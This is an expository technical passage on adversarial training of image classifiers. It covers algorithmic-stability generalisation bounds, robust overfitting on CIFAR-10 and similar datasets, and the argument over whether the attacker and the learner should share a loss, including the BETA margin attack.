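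We can bound $\beta$ for stochastic gradient descent by comparing two runs that make the same random choices on training sets differing in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth in the weights and the step size $\alpha$ is small, a step on a shared example never moves the two runs' weights farther apart. A step on the differing example can add at most $2L\alpha$ to the distance between them, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. Each step draws the differing example with probability $1/n$, so after $T$ steps the gap in risk is at most $2L^2\alpha T/n$.

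An attack can make the runs move apart even when they train on the same example. Suppose a model predicts $\theta x$ with squared loss, the example is $x=1$ with target 1, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. For $\theta$ just above 0, the worst input is 0.5 and the gradient is about −1. For $\theta$ just below 0, the worst input is 1.5 and the gradient is about −3. After one step with $\alpha=0.1$, runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 move to about 0.10 and 0.30. They are then about 100 times as far apart as before. Without the attack, the same step would have brought them closer.

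Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, bound the size of such jumps. Two points of the same attack set are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the weight gradient changes by at most $L_x$ per unit change in the input, a switch between worst inputs changes it by at most $J=2L_x\varepsilon$. Each step can then add $\alpha J$ to the distance between the runs, whichever example it uses. For losses convex in the weights, the expected gap is at most

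$$\frac{2L^2\alpha T}{n}+LJ\alpha T.$$

The second term does not contain $n$. A standard bound on the optimisation error is $D_0^2/(\alpha T)+L^2\alpha$, where $D_0$ is the initial distance to the best weights. Adding this gives a bound on the excess adversarial risk over the best weights. The table gives values of the combined bound for $L=D_0=1$, $\alpha=J=0.01$ and $n=50{,}000$.

| Steps | Optimisation error | Sampling term | Added term | Bound without attack | Bound with attack |
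|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.010 | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 1.010 | 1.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.210 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.024 | 1.024 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.051 | 10.051 |

The bound is lowest after about 1,000 steps with the attack and about 16,000 without it. Ten times as much data would leave the lowest value under attack at 0.21.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, had earlier obtained an added term that grows like $\sqrt T$ but does not depend on the attack radius $\varepsilon$. Xiao and colleagues object that such a bound stays large even as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0 and adversarial training becomes ordinary training. Their own term vanishes as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0 but grows like $T$. Ignoring constants, it is smaller only while $J\sqrt T<L$. After 10,000 steps, this requires $J$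 to be below 1% of $L$. Both papers also give convex examples in which the attack makes the distance between the runs grow at least like $\sqrt T$.

For a fixed network and a fixed number of steps, the weights stay in a bounded region, where the uniform deviation tends to zero as $n$ grows. The actual generalisation gap therefore tends to zero too, even though the added term keeps the stability bound from doing so. Xing and colleagues also note that taking $n^2$ steps of size $n^{-3/2}$ would bring both the stability and the optimisation error down to order $1/\sqrt n$. With the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, this would take 50,000 passes through the data with a step size of about $9\times10^{-8}$, which they consider impractical. They propose adding noise to the weights and inputs instead, so that training rarely reaches a kink.

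A different algorithm can remove the added term from the stability bound. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty $\tfrac p2\|w-u\|^2$ that ties the weights $w$ to an anchor $u$. The algorithm approximately minimises over $w$, moves $u$ part of the way towards the result, and repeats. The penalty leaves the global minimisers unchanged, since it is zero at $w=u$. In the convex case, it makes the problem in $w$ strongly convex, so replacing one of the $n$ training examples moves the solution by at most $2L/(pn)$. It also makes the problem in $u$ smooth. If the algorithm solves the problem in $w$ accurately enough, the whole stability bound shrinks like $1/n$ for a fixed number of steps. The added term therefore comes from using plain gradient descent on a non-smooth loss, not from the minimax objective alone.

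The attack algorithm may also contribute. Xing and colleagues' bound increases with the error of the numerical attack. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, blame the sign function in projected gradient ascent, which can turn a tiny change in a derivative near zero into a full-sized change in the perturbation. They find similar behaviour in a wide family of iterative attacks, so removing the sign function may not be enough. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) proves bounds suggesting that updating the attack and the weights together can give a smaller gap than completing the attack before each weight update.

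Other stability bounds also depend on the strength of the attack. The bounds in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) grow with the radius, and *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) attributes the generalisation error to the perturbation size and the accumulated training steps.

### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting, in which adversarial training past a certain point keeps lowering the adversarial error on training images but raises it on test images. Xiao and colleagues observed the same pattern in 2022 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. On the first three, they trained for 200 passes through the training data and cut the step size tenfold after 100 passes and again after 150. Test accuracy under attack began to fall around the hundredth pass, while training accuracy kept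 rising.

Xiao and colleagues then kept the step size fixed and varied the radius from 2 to 10 on the pixel scale. Accuracy on attacked test images declined faster at larger radii, consistent with the stability bound. The decline was close to linear in the number of steps $T$ at small radii and closer to $\sqrt T$ at large ones. This agreement is only qualitative, since they do not compare the numerical value of the bound with the measured gap. The theory also assumes smooth losses, which ReLU networks do not have.

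The theory accounts for several remedies. Early stopping limits $T$, and averaging the weights during training halves the bound on the generalisation gap. Rice and colleagues, as cited by Li and Telgarsky, proposed that early stopping alone can match many of the later improvements to projected-gradient training. Smoother activations should reduce $L_x$, and Hanneke and Shaeiri cite experiments in which the smooth activation SiLU outperformed ReLU under adversarial training.

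In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 45.8% under their strongest attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture scored 95.2% and 3.5%. By 2022, the newer methods mentioned earlier had reached robust accuracies of about 80% on training images and 60% on test images. About half of the 40% robust test error was therefore present on the training images, and the rest was the gap between training and test error. Better generalisation would not remove the training error, which can come from imperfect optimisation, a network that is too small, or attack sets that overlap.

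Adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy when there are few training examples. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) shows this for a class of visible perturbations. With enough examples, adversarial training helps against the same perturbations.

### Should attacker and learner share a loss?

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that adversarial training solves the wrong problem. The learner and the attacker both use a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which bounds the error count from above, up to a constant factor. Minimising this bound makes sense for the learner, but an attacker who maximises it may not cause an error.

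In one example, the attacker can make the classifier produce one of two outputs. With ten classes, the first might give the correct class probability 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first output and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker maximizing cross-entropy chooses the first, even though only the second is a misclassification.

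Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker maximise the largest margin by which any wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's. A perturbation that exactly maximises this margin causes an error whenever any allowed perturbation can. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed inputs, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Their attack, BETA, runs gradient ascent separately against each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. This takes nine runs per image for ten classes and 999 for a thousand.

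With two classes, the proposal changes nothing, because cross-entropy depends only on the margin and the same input maximises both objectives. The counterexample with two classes on the same ball, which shows that convex losses are inconsistent, also applies to the new game.

With more than two classes, an attack that exactly maximizes the cross-entropy can miss an error only when the maximum is between $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. If the correct class has the highest probability, that probability is at least $1/K$, so the cross-entropy is at most $\ln K$. Any attack that raises it above $\ln K$, which is about 2.30 for ten classes, therefore causes an error. If the maximum is below $\ln 2$, the correct class has probability above $1/2$ under every allowed perturbation, so no error is possible.

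With exact attacks, the adversarial error is at most 1.44 times the adversarial cross-entropy, so Robey and colleagues go too far in stating that the surrogate game removes all guarantees on robustness. Their own objective gives a bound of the same form that is at least as tight, because the loss at the margin attacker's input cannot exceed the largest loss on the attack set.

Danskin's theorem does not apply to the new game, because the theorem requires the attacker to maximise the same loss that the learner minimises. When their objectives differ, a small change in the weights can move the attack and thereby change the learner's loss. A gradient computed with the attack held fixed omits this effect.

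In experiments on CIFAR-10, BETA matched AutoAttack, a standard and much more complicated combination of attacks, against leading robust classifiers. Training with BETA gave robustness comparable to standard adversarial training and showed no robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from using the wrong surrogate. But the anchored method of 2024 also reduces it, even though the attacker and the learner still share a loss. An experiment with two classes could help test the conclusion, because the two games are then identical and any robust overfitting must have another cause.
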